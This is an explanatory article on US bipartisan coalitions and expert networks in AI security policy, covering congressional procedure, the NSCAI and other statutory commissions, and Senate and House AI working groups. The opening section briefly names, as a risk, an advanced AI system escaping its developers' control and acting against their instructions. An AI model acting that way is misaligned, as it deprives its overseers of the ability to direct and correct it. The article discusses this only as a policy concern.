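# Bipartisan Coalitions and Expert Networks in AI Security Policy

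## What bipartisan coalitions on AI security are and where they act

Bipartisan coalitions on AI security are groups of US Democrats and Republicans who work together to reduce the risk of serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. They include sitting legislators, former defence and intelligence officials, and technical specialists. Members may come from different organisations and have different motives. For example, a senator worried about China and a researcher worried about losing control of AI systems can back the same clause of a bill. Since 2018, their members have sat on commissions that Congress created, run congressional working groups, published research and joint letters, and negotiated over legislation.

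The term AI security covers several dangers. People may misuse a model to build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. A criminal or a foreign intelligence service may steal a model and run it without the developer's safeguards. Developers may lose control of a system that acts against their instructions. A rival state may obtain key hardware, above all the specialised chips used to train large models. Most of the concern is about frontier models, which are among the most advanced of their time.

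Much of American AI politics concerns issues other than security, and these draw different alliances. Civil rights groups lead the campaign against biased hiring and lending software, mostly with Democratic support. Trade unions are prominent in the debate over jobs. Children's safety brings together parents' groups, social conservatives, progressive critics of the technology companies and state attorneys general from both parties. On AI security, the typical partners are former national security officials, legislators who want to deny China advanced technology, and researchers who study dangerous capabilities. The boundaries between these issues are loose, and the phrase "AI safety" blurs them further. *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reports that two days after the November 2026 elections, the technology-policy coalition Chamber of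 Progress asked for AI safety standards along with more attention to consumer protection. A single bill can also affect several of these issues. Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption, so a legislator with little interest in bioweapons may still vote against an AI security bill because it would override a children's safety law in her own state.

### The routes to policy

A coalition that wants a new law usually begins with an ordinary bill. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the stages. A member introduces the bill, and the chamber refers it to the committee responsible for its subject. Committees receive far more bills than they can examine, and the chair chooses which to consider, so a bill the chair dislikes normally goes no further. If the committee takes up the bill, members vote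 on amendments and then decide by majority vote whether to send it to the full chamber.

In the House of Representatives, the majority party's leaders decide what comes to a vote. The House passes most bills under suspension of the rules, a procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments and requires two-thirds of those voting. The 2024 election gave Republicans 220 seats and Democrats 215, so with every member voting, a united Republican party still needed 70 Democrats to reach the required 290 votes. The majority's leaders can instead use the Rules Committee, which they control, to bring up a bill under a special rule that lets a simple majority pass it.

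Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, where a simple majority cannot end debate on most questions. Opponents can therefore hold a bill up indefinitely by filibuster, which means prolonging debate or threatening to. Sixteen senators can file a motion to end debate, known as cloture, but it normally needs 60 of the 100 votes to pass. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*, most bills face this obstacle twice, first on the motion to take the bill up and then on the bill itself. Both chambers must then agree to identical text. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Overrides are rare, so sponsors usually have to accommodate the president well before the final vote.

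The 60-vote threshold is a Senate rule, which a majority of senators can change. In 2026 President Donald Trump pressed Senate Republicans to abolish the filibuster to pass a voter identification bill, according to Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026), and some senators put their positions in writing. The decision now falls to the Democrats, whose caucus will hold 56 seats from January 2027. *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026), an article by the reform group Expand Democracy in Independent Voter News, counts at least four caucus members who publicly oppose outright abolition, and the leadership can lose no more than five votes. Even without the filibuster, Democrats would still need Republican help, because Trump keeps his veto until January 2029 and their caucus is 11 votes short of an override.

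Senators can skip most of this procedure by unanimous consent. If nobody objects to a request to take up a bill, the Senate proceeds at once. A single objection defeats the request. A senator's advance warning of an objection is called a hold, and leaders often do not make the request after receiving one. The route suits modest measures that no senator opposes strongly enough to block.

Many AI provisions have instead moved through Congress in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, so it is a dependable way to pass measures that would never get floor time alone. The Armed Services Committees of the two chambers write the bill, and their chairs and senior minority members settle the final text, largely in private. An AI clause needs a supporter among those negotiators and no determined opponent chairing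 another committee with a claim to the subject. The clause itself does not need the support of 60 senators, because senators vote on the whole act and few will reject a defence bill over one clause. But a handful of people can also remove the clause without a public vote.

Budget reconciliation, a procedure for bills on taxes, spending and federal debt, requires the least support from the minority party. Senate debate on these bills is time-limited, so senators can't filibuster them, and they pass by simple majority. A party that holds the presidency and both chambers can therefore act alone. However, the Byrd rule limits what the bills may contain. Any senator can challenge a provision whose budgetary effect is merely incidental to its policy, and if the challenge succeeds, the provision is removed unless 60 senators vote to keep it. Funding for a laboratory that tests AI models could qualify,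 but a legal requirement that companies test their models would be much harder to include.

The president can issue an executive order to federal agencies without a coalition, but only within the powers that the Constitution and existing laws provide. The order cannot appropriate money or give an agency authority that Congress has withheld. The next president can revoke it by signing another, as Donald Trump did in January 2025 with Joe Biden's main order on AI.

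### Who takes part, and what they bring

Only sitting legislators can vote on a bill, and committee chairs also decide what gets a vote. Legislators' staff draft much of the text, usually with nonpartisan lawyers in each chamber's Office of the Legislative Counsel. Sponsors often circulate a letter asking colleagues to co-sponsor, and a list of co-sponsors from both parties may be the earliest public sign of a coalition. Former officials supply credibility. When a retired general or a former deputy secretary of defense tells a doubtful member that a threat is real, the member has less reason to suspect an electoral motive. Researchers supply evidence. Companies bring money and knowledge of their own models that outsiders can't check, but they have an obvious stake in the result. Advocacy groups also contribute money, and they can organise voters.

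Specialists who move among research bodies, government and Congress form an expert network when jobs, fellowships, joint papers and funding connect them. The political scientist Paul Sabatier reviewed decades of policy studies in *Toward Better Theories of the Policy Process* (1991) and found that people in politics mostly use research to support positions they already hold or to attack an opponent's. A single study rarely sways a major decision, and when one does, it usually comes from a source that every side respects. More often, findings accumulate over years and slowly change officials' sense of how serious a problem is and what causes it. Sabatier also noted that legislators who don't specialize in a subject tend to take cues from those who do. In a subject as technical as AI, this gives a few well-informed members of each party more influence than their votes alone would.

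### Two theories of expert and political alliances

Political scientists have two well-known accounts of how such people come to act together. One is the advocacy coalition framework, which Sabatier introduced in 1988. The other comes from Peter Haas's *Introduction* (1992), the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization* on expertise and diplomacy.

Haas described an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge. Its members may come from several disciplines, but they share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem and which policies would help, standards for what counts as valid knowledge, and a policy project. These experts gain influence when officials face an unfamiliar technical problem and may not know what their own interests are.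 The officials ask them to interpret the evidence, then delegate work to them. If the experts gain posts inside the administration, their views can become part of its routine. The special issue applied the idea to cases such as nuclear arms control and the protection of the ozone layer.

Haas accepted that the distribution of power limits what experts can achieve. One contributor, John Ikenberry, studied the economists who helped design the economic settlement after the Second World War and found expert agreement possible only in areas "removed from the political whirl". That is a serious limit for AI policy, which was highly political after 2023. Cross's *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (2013) argued that researchers had applied the concept too narrowly, mostly to groups of scientists. The wider reading suits AI security, where former officials and lawyers do much of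 the work. But an expert network is not automatically an epistemic community. Specialists on AI security can agree that China should not have the best chips and still disagree about how likely loss of control is, or what evidence would settle it.

Sabatier started from conflict. An advocacy coalition, in his definition, consists of people from many public and private organisations who share basic beliefs and try over time to turn the rules of government institutions to their goals. Rival coalitions compete within one policy field, and policy brokers, who care more about keeping the system stable than about any particular goal, mediate between them. In 1991 Sabatier divided beliefs simply into core and secondary. The three-level version is now the usual one, and Weible and Nohrstedt (2012) summarise it as follows, here with examples from AI policy:

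- Deep core beliefs are general values, such as how much weight to give individual liberty against collective safety. They hardly ever change.
- Policy core beliefs apply to one field, for example whether government should be able to stop the release of a dangerous model. They change with difficulty.
- Secondary beliefs concern means: which agency should run the tests, how large a model must be before the rules apply, how high the fines should go. Bargaining and new evidence can shift them.

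Sabatier expected coalitions' core beliefs, and therefore their membership, to stay fairly stable for a decade or more. He expected learning to affect mostly secondary matters, and policy to change fundamentally when one dominant coalition replaced another, chiefly because of events outside the field. In his example, oil prices, the Republican victories of 1980 and decisions on tax and energy had all affected American air pollution policy. He also reported critics' objection that the framework neglected interests in favour of beliefs, which bears directly on AI because companies have billions of dollars at stake. Weible and Nohrstedt add that people in these conflicts are prone to a "devil shift", in which they think their opponents are more powerful and more malicious than they really are.

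A bipartisan alliance fits this framework awkwardly because its members often differ in their deep core beliefs, and some also differ in their policy core beliefs. The textbook chapter *Advocacy Coalitions* quotes an early definition that also requires "a nontrivial degree of coordinated activity" over time. A joint letter that people sign once does not show such coordination. So a bipartisan coalition may be an advocacy coalition in Sabatier's sense, or it may be a temporary bargain among members of several such coalitions.

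### Why blocking is easier than enacting

An enacting coalition must agree on the text of a new law and pass it. A blocking coalition needs only to agree that a proposal should fail. Suppose that a bill would require a Commerce Department office to approve every frontier model before release, and would override state AI laws. An imaginary Senate contains three factions:

- Forty senators oppose any requirement for government approval.
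- Thirty-five want the approval requirement but insist on keeping state laws.
- Twenty-five want approval and a single national rule, but think the Commerce Department too close to industry and want the office elsewhere.

All 100 members vote against the bill. Any two factions would have the 60 votes to close debate, but no two can agree on a replacement. The faction of 40 cannot join either of the others without accepting an approval requirement. The factions of 35 and 25 agree on requiring approval and could settle the question of the department, but they want opposite things done with state laws. The status quo survives, although nobody in the chamber has defended it. In the real Senate, 41 members can keep debate open, even if their reasons differ.

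Each additional stage makes a bill harder to pass, because opponents need to block it only once. A bill might have to survive a committee in each chamber, a House floor vote, two Senate cloture votes and the president's decision. If it had an 80 per cent chance at each of these six stages, and the chances were independent, it would become law about 26 per cent of the time (0.8^6). Real chances are not independent, since a bill with strong support in one chamber often has it in the other, so this calculation overstates the difficulty.

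Opponents' advantage in blocking legislation has two limits. To stop a clause in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), they may have to threaten the whole defence bill, which is politically much riskier than blocking a separate measure. And once a law passes, the advantage shifts to its supporters, because anyone who wants to repeal it must then build a coalition to pass new legislation.

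### Presidents and majorities, 2017 to January 2027

In this period, one party held the presidency and both chambers for most of three two-year Congresses: Republicans in those that began in 2017 and 2025, and Democrats in the one that began in 2021. Neither party ever had 60 senators. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, Miller reported in *Balance of power latest* (2026), and Trump has promised to veto their agenda, according to PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026). The seat numbers up to 2026 come from the U.S. Senate's record and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Party Divisions of the House of Representatives, 1789 to Present*, which gives initial election results. Independent senators are counted with the Democrats.

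| Dates | President | Senate majority | House majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2017 to January 3, 2019 | Donald Trump (Republican) | Republican, 52–48, later 51–49 | Republican, 241–194 |
| January 3, 2019 to January 3, 2021 | Trump | Republican, 53–47 | Democratic, 235–199 |
| January 3 to January 20, 2021 | Trump | Republican, 51–48, one seat vacant | Democratic, 222–212 |
| January 20, 2021 to January 3, 2023 | Joe Biden (Democrat) | Democratic, 50–50 with the vice president's casting vote | Democratic, 222–212 |
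| January 3, 2023 to January 3, 2025 | Biden | Democratic, 51–49 | Republican, 222–213 |
| January 3 to January 20, 2025 | Biden | Republican, 53–47 | Republican, 220–215 |
| January 20, 2025 to January 3, 2027 | Trump | Republican, 53–47 | Republican, 220–215 |
| From January 3, 2027 | Trump | Democratic, 56–44 | Democratic |

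## Commissions created by Congress

A statutory commission is a temporary body that Congress creates by law to take evidence on a question and write a report recommending action. Legislators who lack the time or knowledge to settle a technical matter can hand it to people who have both. Because leaders of each party choose some of the members, neither party can easily dismiss the advice as partisan. But a commission can only advise. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Judge Trevor McFadden of the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that the commission lacked "substantial independent authority", which depends mainly on powers to investigate and to make final, binding decisions.

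The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) worked from 2018 to 2021. Elise Stefanik, a Republican representative from New York, proposed it in a bill in March 2018, and Congress created it in section 1051 of the defence act for fiscal 2019. The law required the members to consider how to advance the development of AI for national security and defence. Slides that NSCAI (2020) released in the lawsuit list the topics Congress set, starting with American competitiveness and then ways to keep a technological advantage. The list also includes research, the workforce, foreign investment, ethics and data standards. The one topic devoted to risk concerns military uses of AI, including the laws of war and the danger of escalation. Congress did not mention the theft of models or loss of control over them, although the commission could have examined both under a clause on how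 to manage AI as it evolves.

### Who chose the members

Twelve of the 15 commissioners were chosen by members of Congress, with the chair and the senior minority member of six committees each picking one, which gave each party six choices. The secretary of defense chose two commissioners and the secretary of commerce chose one, as HSToday and Inside Defense reported. Inside Defense traced the appointments through congressional records. Some summaries say incorrectly that Congress picked all 15.

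| Committee | Republican leader's choice | Democratic leader's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Armed Services | Katharina McFarland, former Pentagon acquisition official | Robert Work, former deputy secretary of defense |
| House Armed Services | Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google | Eric Horvitz, Microsoft Research |
| Senate Intelligence | Jason Matheny, former head of the intelligence agencies' research arm | Chris Darby, head of In-Q-Tel, the CIA-backed venture fund |
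| House Intelligence | Safra Catz, chief executive of Oracle | Steve Chien, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory |
| Senate Commerce | José-Marie Griffiths, president of Dakota State University | Ken Ford, Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition |
| House Energy and Commerce | Andy Jassy, chief executive of Amazon Web Services | Mignon Clyburn, former member of the Federal Communications Commission |

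The Pentagon added William Mark of the research institute SRI International and Andrew Moore of Google. The Commerce Department added the venture capitalist Gilman Louie. Republicans therefore chose nine members and Democrats six, but the appointer's party did not reliably indicate a member's politics. Mac Thornberry, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, appointed Schmidt, who had supported Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. The members elected Schmidt as chair and Work, who had served in Barack Obama's Pentagon, as vice chair.

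Commissioners kept their seats for the life of the commission. This soon mattered because Democrats won the House in November 2018 and several of the legislators who had made appointments swapped roles or left, but their successors could not replace any commissioner. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, had first chosen Senator Martin Heinrich, but the Senate Ethics Committee advised that Heinrich could not serve, so the commission had no sitting legislator among its members.

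When President Trump signed the act, he listed section 1051 among the provisions that he said raised constitutional concerns, writing that it "purports to establish" a commission in the executive branch (White House, 2018). His administration still cooperated with the commission, and a budget official ordered the transfer of $10.0 million to it from defence funds (Department of Defense, 2020).

### From briefings to draft laws

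C4ISRNET's *Is $10 million and 22 months enough to shape the future* (2019) gave February 2019 as the commission's first reporting deadline, but the members did not meet until March. The Washington Times (2019) reported that members of Congress and officials from the Pentagon, the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies briefed them at the start. By November they had received more than 200 briefings, some of them classified. Congress gave them another year in the next defence act, which moved the final report to March 2021 and the closing date to October.

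Ylli Bajraktari, a former Pentagon and National Security Council official, directed NSCAI's staff. In the commission's *Final Report*, he thanked departments for lending civilian and military personnel and described working closely with congressional staff. The borrowed staff helped the commission do more with a small budget, and some of them knew from experience what the agencies they were drafting advice for would accept.

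The members published an interim report with 27 initial judgements in November 2019. Before their final report, they issued a first set of recommendations in March 2020, while the Armed Services Committees were preparing the next defence bill, and a second set of 35 actions in July. Clyburn and Griffiths were among the commissioners who testified before a House Armed Services subcommittee chaired by James Langevin, a Democrat from Rhode Island. The subcommittee's senior Republican was Stefanik, who had proposed the commission.

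The final report came out on March 1, 2021, in two parts, one on defence and one on technological competition. The commissioners warned that the United States was not ready to defend itself or compete in the AI era. They wanted federal spending on non-defence AI research to double every year, from $2 billion in 2022 to $32 billion in 2026. They also attached draft legislative text to many of the proposals, so a legislator could give the wording to committee staff and skip months of drafting, although the text still needed a sponsor and a bill to include it.

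### What happened to the recommendations

Congress adopted most of the commission's March 2020 proposals in the defence act for fiscal 2021. Trump vetoed the act in December 2020 over unrelated disputes about internet companies' legal protections and the names of military bases. Both chambers overrode him, the only override of his first term. The proposals became law despite the veto because they were part of a bill that large majorities in both parties wanted.

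One proposal that began this way was a shared national computing resource for AI researchers who could not afford their own. The 2021 act created a task force to plan it. In January 2023 the task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years. It did not get the money, but President Biden then ordered a pilot, which the National Science Foundation opened in January 2024 using existing agency budgets and computing time donated by companies. The commission shares the credit with Stanford University and other universities, which had campaigned for the same resource.

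The commission's influence on semiconductor policy is harder to isolate. The commissioners asked for a tax credit for building chip factories in the United States, and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 created a 25 per cent credit. But legislators from both parties had introduced a chip subsidy bill in June 2020, nine months before the commission's final report, and a global chip shortage persuaded Congress more than any report did.

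The commissioners urged the United States to affirm that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from China and Russia. Of their proposals, this was the closest to today's worries about loss of control, and it did not require legislation. The Biden administration included a version of the policy in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and in November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision. Diplomats had other reasons to want this agreement, so the commission was at most an early advocate.

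The commission failed to change immigration law. Its members wanted to give a green card, which confers permanent residence, to everyone who earned a doctorate in AI at an accredited American university. In February 2022 the House passed a broader measure, exempting foreign scientists from the annual green card limits, as part of its version of the bill that became the CHIPS and Science Act, but negotiators dropped it. Immigration law belongs to the Judiciary Committees, whose leaders had appointed nobody to the commission and had no stake in its success. The defence and intelligence committees, which had appointed eight members between them, could not make the change on their own.

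Other cases are hard to classify as successes or failures. The commissioners proposed a digital service academy, an accredited university that would train technologists in return for government service. The defence act for fiscal 2023 created a Cyber and Digital Service Academy, but it is a scholarship programme at existing universities.

A commonly cited estimate is that Congress and the executive branch had carried out about 20 per cent of NSCAI's recommendations by December 2024. It is cited without saying who did the count or how each recommendation was graded, so readers cannot check how cases like the academy were scored. It is plausible as a rough guide, since small changes to the Pentagon's organisation passed easily but the final report also asked for much larger sums and for new institutions outside defence.

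### Industry members, closed meetings and China

Four members worked for Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Oracle when they joined, and Schmidt had run Google for a decade. Louie sat on technical advisory boards at Google and at Lockheed Martin, the arms manufacturer. These companies stood to gain from more government spending on AI, which the commission recommended. In the commission's defence, few people outside large companies had built AI systems at scale, and Congress kept the power to reject any proposal. The members' employers were also commercial rivals. Inside Defense noted that Oracle and Amazon were then fighting in court over a huge Pentagon cloud contract. This rivalry would have made it hard for one company to steer the commission in its own favour, but it would not have prevented advice that suited the whole industry.

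The commission did much of its early work in private. In September 2019, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a non-profit research group, asked for the commission's records and advance notice of its meetings. The commission acknowledged the request but sent nothing, and EPIC sued two weeks later. According to Lawfare, EPIC argued that the public needs to see how the government's advisers reach their conclusions because AI decisions affect privacy, civil rights and security.

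The case concerned the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request existing records from a federal agency, and the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which makes advisory bodies announce their meetings, open them to the public and publish their papers. Government lawyers first argued that the commission was not an agency and therefore did not have to release its records. McFadden rejected that argument in December 2019. EPIC's *VICTORY* (2019) quotes him comparing the government's reading of the law to "a stranger offering candy to a child". The lawyers then argued that if the commission was an agency, it could not also be an advisory committee. In June 2020 McFadden held that it was both.

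The parties settled in July 2021. Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021) quotes EPIC calling the case "a great success" that had opened key meetings. The commission had a fair reason to close some sessions, since members were hearing classified information and the open-meetings law allows closure in such cases. It had less excuse for not publishing even notices and agendas. By the June 2020 ruling, the commission had issued the recommendations that Congress would adopt most readily, so EPIC gained access to the later stages, when the commission had less influence.

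A third criticism was that the commission treated AI as a contest with China. The executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report* refers to a "race for AI supremacy". Mary Wareham, of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, said in January 2021 that the emphasis on matching Chinese and Russian investment would encourage arms races. If both governments think they are racing, each has a reason to shorten testing, which makes accidents more likely. Work replied that autonomous weapons might make fewer mistakes than soldiers, and that it would be wrong not to find out. The commissioners also opposed a treaty banning such weapons because they doubted anyone could verify it.

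Congress had largely fixed this emphasis in the law, and the shared emphasis helped keep the members united. In Sabatier's terms, Republicans and Democrats who disagreed on deep core beliefs about the role of government could share a policy core belief that China should not lead in AI. Specialists in catastrophic risk could still serve. A Republican senator chose Matheny, who had worked on threats to human survival at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. But the members agreed much more fully on building AI than on restraining it. They never had to decide whether the government should be able to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

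### How commissions outlive their mandate

The commission closed on October 1, 2021. That month Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit that continues the commission's work with money from his family's philanthropic fund. Bajraktari moved from the commission to run it. Work joined its board of advisers, as did Thornberry, who had appointed Schmidt to the commission in 2018. The group publishes studies of technological competition and holds a large annual AI exhibition in Washington.

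This arrangement preserved the commission's contacts and expertise and has no closing date. It also removed some of the features that had made the commission bipartisan by design. Party leaders no longer choose the members, Congress no longer sets the questions, and the initial funding came from one family's fund. Because SCSP is private, it is not subject to the open-records and open-meetings laws that EPIC had enforced against the commission.

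Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in the same 2018 defence act to find a strategy against major cyberattacks. Its chairmen were Senator Angus King of Maine, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican. The law reserved seats for members of Congress and senior officials. Langevin held one of the congressional seats while chairing the House subcommittee that handled military cyber policy. He and the other legislators on the commission could therefore write its advice into bills themselves.

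The members published 82 recommendations in March 2020 and added more in later papers, for a total of 116. They proposed a national cyber director in the White House, and Congress created the office in the fiscal 2021 defence act, which Trump had vetoed. The same act required the commission to report every year on the status of its recommendations. When the commission's mandate ended, its staff continued as CSC 2.0, which MeriTalk describes as led by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute.

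The *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2025), the fifth edition, lists the yearly figures for the original 82 recommendations. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, was the commission's executive director.

| Year | Fully implemented | Nearing implementation | On track | Limited progress or significant barriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 22.0% | 13.4% | 43.9% | 20.8% |
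| 2022 | 30.5% | 28.0% | 26.8% | 14.6% |
| 2023 | 40.2% | 28.0% | 22.0% | 9.7% |
| 2024 | 47.6% | 31.7% | 12.2% | 8.5% |
| 2025 | 35.4% | 34.1% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

The share of recommendations that were fully implemented rose by about eight and a half percentage points a year under Biden, then fell by twelve in the first year of Trump's second term, from 39 of 82 in 2024 to 29 in 2025. CyberScoop noted that the 2025 edition was the first to record a decline. Few of the recommendations that were no longer fully implemented dropped to the lowest grade. The share in the top two grades combined fell from about 79 per cent to just under 70.

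Ma and Montgomery attributed the reversal mainly to cuts and closures. The administration proposed cutting the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's budget by nearly 17 per cent and its workforce by about a third. It also abolished a council that had given companies legal protection for sharing information with the government. The Biden administration had revived the centre that combined intelligence on cyber threats, but in August 2025 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced its closure.

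The national cyber director's office, which Congress had created by statute, survived, and in August 2025 the Senate confirmed Trump's nominee, Sean Cairncross, as the third director. But a president can still deprive a statutory office of staff and money. Congress had written the State Department's cyber bureau into law in 2022, and the administration still broke up its expertise and took away resources. The commission also had fewer defenders in Congress by then, since King was the only one of its four legislators still in office.

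These percentages are the best record that any of the commissions has produced, but they have weaknesses. The graders belong to the commission's own successor body and want its advice adopted, though they did publish a result that made their project look less successful. Their definitions are also loose. A recommendation counts as implemented once a law passes, a president issues an order or someone takes "other definitive action", and it can count as on track when officials are only considering it. Under a strict reading of these definitions, budget cuts could not undo an item that was already law, so the graders must also have looked at how well programmes were working. Ma and Montgomery's summary also says that more than three-quarters of all 116 recommendations were implemented or nearly so, but their own chart supports 68 per cent at most.

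The Solarium's 48 per cent and NSCAI's 20 per cent were counted using different methods, and the Solarium members could build on existing cyber agencies, so the figures don't show that the Solarium model works more than twice as well. Still, having legislators as members probably helped, because they could sponsor the bills and speak for them in negotiations. NSCAI had to find others to do both.

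### The biotechnology commission

Congress again included legislators as members when it created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology in the defence act for fiscal 2022. Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, chaired it. The other legislators were Senator Alex Padilla and Representative Ro Khanna, both California Democrats, and Representative Stephanie Bice, an Oklahoma Republican. Schmidt was also a member, an example of how these commissions draw on the same people.

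The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology published its final report in April 2025, closely following NSCAI's pattern. Its members warned that China was overtaking the United States in biotechnology, and asked for at least $15 billion over five years and a national coordination office in the White House. Biotechnology overlaps with AI security because AI models can help design biological agents, and because large biological datasets are valuable for training them.

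The report appeared less than three months into Trump's second term, when the administration was cutting research budgets. Young and other commissioners introduced a bill to create the coordination office soon afterwards, but Congress had not passed it by the end of 2025. Congress did include several of the commission's military proposals in the defence act for fiscal 2026. As with NSCAI, it was quicker to change how the Pentagon worked than to create a new civilian office. The biotechnology commission has one practical advantage over NSCAI, which closed seven months after publishing its final report, because its members stayed in place after theirs to press for action.

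### Calls for a new AI commission

None of these bodies was responsible for deciding how the government should regulate frontier models. In June 2023 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Ken Buck, a Republican, proposed a 20-member commission to do so, with each party choosing half of its members. Their bill did not pass.

Zoë Baird revived the idea in October 2026 in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026), urging Congress to create a bipartisan commission that would issue its first report within six months. Baird is a senior fellow at the Center for American Progress, a research group close to the Democrats, and advised Biden's commerce secretary. She wants the commission to include the leaders of the relevant congressional committees, former officials, AI developers, independent experts and representatives of the public interest. They would decide what powers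 the government needs, what developers owe the public and how the two should share information. NSCAI's mandate put competition first, but Baird also wants the members to consider agreements with China, arguing that the Chinese government has its own reasons to fear losing control of AI.

Her main precedent is the response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Markle Foundation, which she then led, convened a private task force in April 2002, before any government commission was at work. Within six months the task force had a plan for sharing intelligence between agencies. The official 9/11 Commission later gave its ideas authority by adopting them, and Congress put them into law. NSCAI and SCSP came in the opposite order, with the commission first and the private group second. The Markle precedent suggests that a new AI commission could start from proposals that research groups have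 already drafted.

A commission can also give legislators an excuse to wait. Baird anticipates this by asking for government safety reviews and independent reviewers inside AI companies immediately. Her timetable is a bigger problem. She hopes to have a new Congress ready to act by spring 2027, but NSCAI's members first met seven months after the president signed the law that created it. If Congress created a new commission in January 2027 and its members took as long to assemble, they would first meet in August, and a report six months later would arrive in February 2028.

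## Working groups, caucuses and pairs of sponsors in Congress

Members of Congress can also organise across party lines without passing a law to create a commission. On AI they have done so in three ways. Party leaders have set up temporary groups to study AI for a whole chamber. Members have formed caucuses, which are voluntary associations of legislators with a shared interest. Pairs of members, one from each party, have sponsored bills or signed letters together. None of these arrangements gives its members new power over legislation.

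| Group | Who chose the members | Powers | What it produced | What became law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate AI working group, 2023–24 | Four senators, led by the majority leader, formed it themselves | Could invite experts and advise committees | Nine closed forums and a policy roadmap | No rules for frontier models |
| House Bipartisan Task Force on AI, 2024 | The Speaker and the minority leader, 12 from each party | Could study and recommend | A 273-page report and endorsements of 14 bills | None of the 14 bills in that Congress |
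| Senate AI Caucus, from 2019 | Senators join voluntarily | Can hold briefings | Bills that its members sponsor | 15 bills, by its own count |
| House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, from November 2026 | Representatives join voluntarily | Can hold briefings and endorse bills | A list of aims | Nothing yet |
| Hawley–Blumenthal, Moran–Lieu and Cantwell–Rounds | The partners choose each other | Can introduce bills and send letters | A framework, three bills and three letters | None of the three bills |

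### Groups formed by party leaders

Chuck Schumer of New York, then the Democratic majority leader, formed the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group in 2023 with Democrat Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young, who also chaired the biotechnology commission. The four wrote in their May 2024 roadmap that they wanted to supplement the work of the Senate's committees because AI did not fit within any one committee's jurisdiction. They began with three briefings for senators in the summer of 2023, the last of them classified. Between September and December they held nine "AI Insight Forums" on subjects ranging from jobs and copyright to national security. Any senator could attend, but the forums were closed to the press and the public.

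The guest list for the first forum drew immediate complaints. Lazzaro (2023) wrote in *2023's most pleasant surprise* that the organisers had invited only powerful technology executives. The group's own attendance list is more mixed. Of the 31 guests, 16 came from technology companies, counting Bill Gates, who no longer ran Microsoft. The rest included three union leaders, three civil rights representatives, and Eric Schmidt and Ylli Bajraktari of SCSP, the private successor to NSCAI. Later sessions brought in more academics and critics of the industry. For example, the forum on high-impact uses of AI heard from the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and from Lisa Rice, who leads the National Fair Housing Alliance.

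Mike Capps, chief executive of the software company Howso, attended the seventh forum and defended holding it behind closed doors. He told Lazzaro that nobody was performing for television and that he saw about 80 congressional staff taking notes. Young said he had expected more disagreement among senators about the role of government. But senators at a forum did not have to vote, and it is much easier to agree that AI is risky than to agree on which agency should be able to hold back a model.

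The roadmap was most specific about money. The four senators asked for at least $32 billion a year in non-defence spending on AI innovation, a figure they took from NSCAI's final report. They also identified many of the security questions that Congress was still debating in 2026, but left them to the committees. These included when the law should require tests before a company releases a model, whether export controls (rules that require government permission to send listed goods or technology abroad) should cover powerful AI systems, and when a system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as it does nuclear weapons data.

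Several experts who had taken part were angry. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House official who had spoken at the second forum, said he felt "betrayed" (Lazzaro, 2024, *Senate AI group punts on regulation*). Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, called the forums "a stalling tactic" and argued that the senators had diverted the momentum for regulation into private meetings that industry dominated. Schumer replied that AI was changing too quickly to regulate easily and said, "We didn't want to rush this."

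Schumer's reply is a good reason to avoid detailed technical rules, but a weaker one for not recommending even a general requirement to test dangerous models, since such a law could leave the details to an agency that updates them. The critics, however, had little evidence that the senators meant to delay anything, and the committees remained free to act throughout. In 2024, after the forums had ended, Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Democrat who then chaired the Commerce Committee, wrote a bill with Young to give the AI Safety Institute a basis in law. The institute was the Commerce Department's AI testing body, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Three senators from each party led the bill, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*. The committee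 approved it in July 2024, but the full Senate never voted on it. Congress also did not pass the emergency funding that the working group had asked for.

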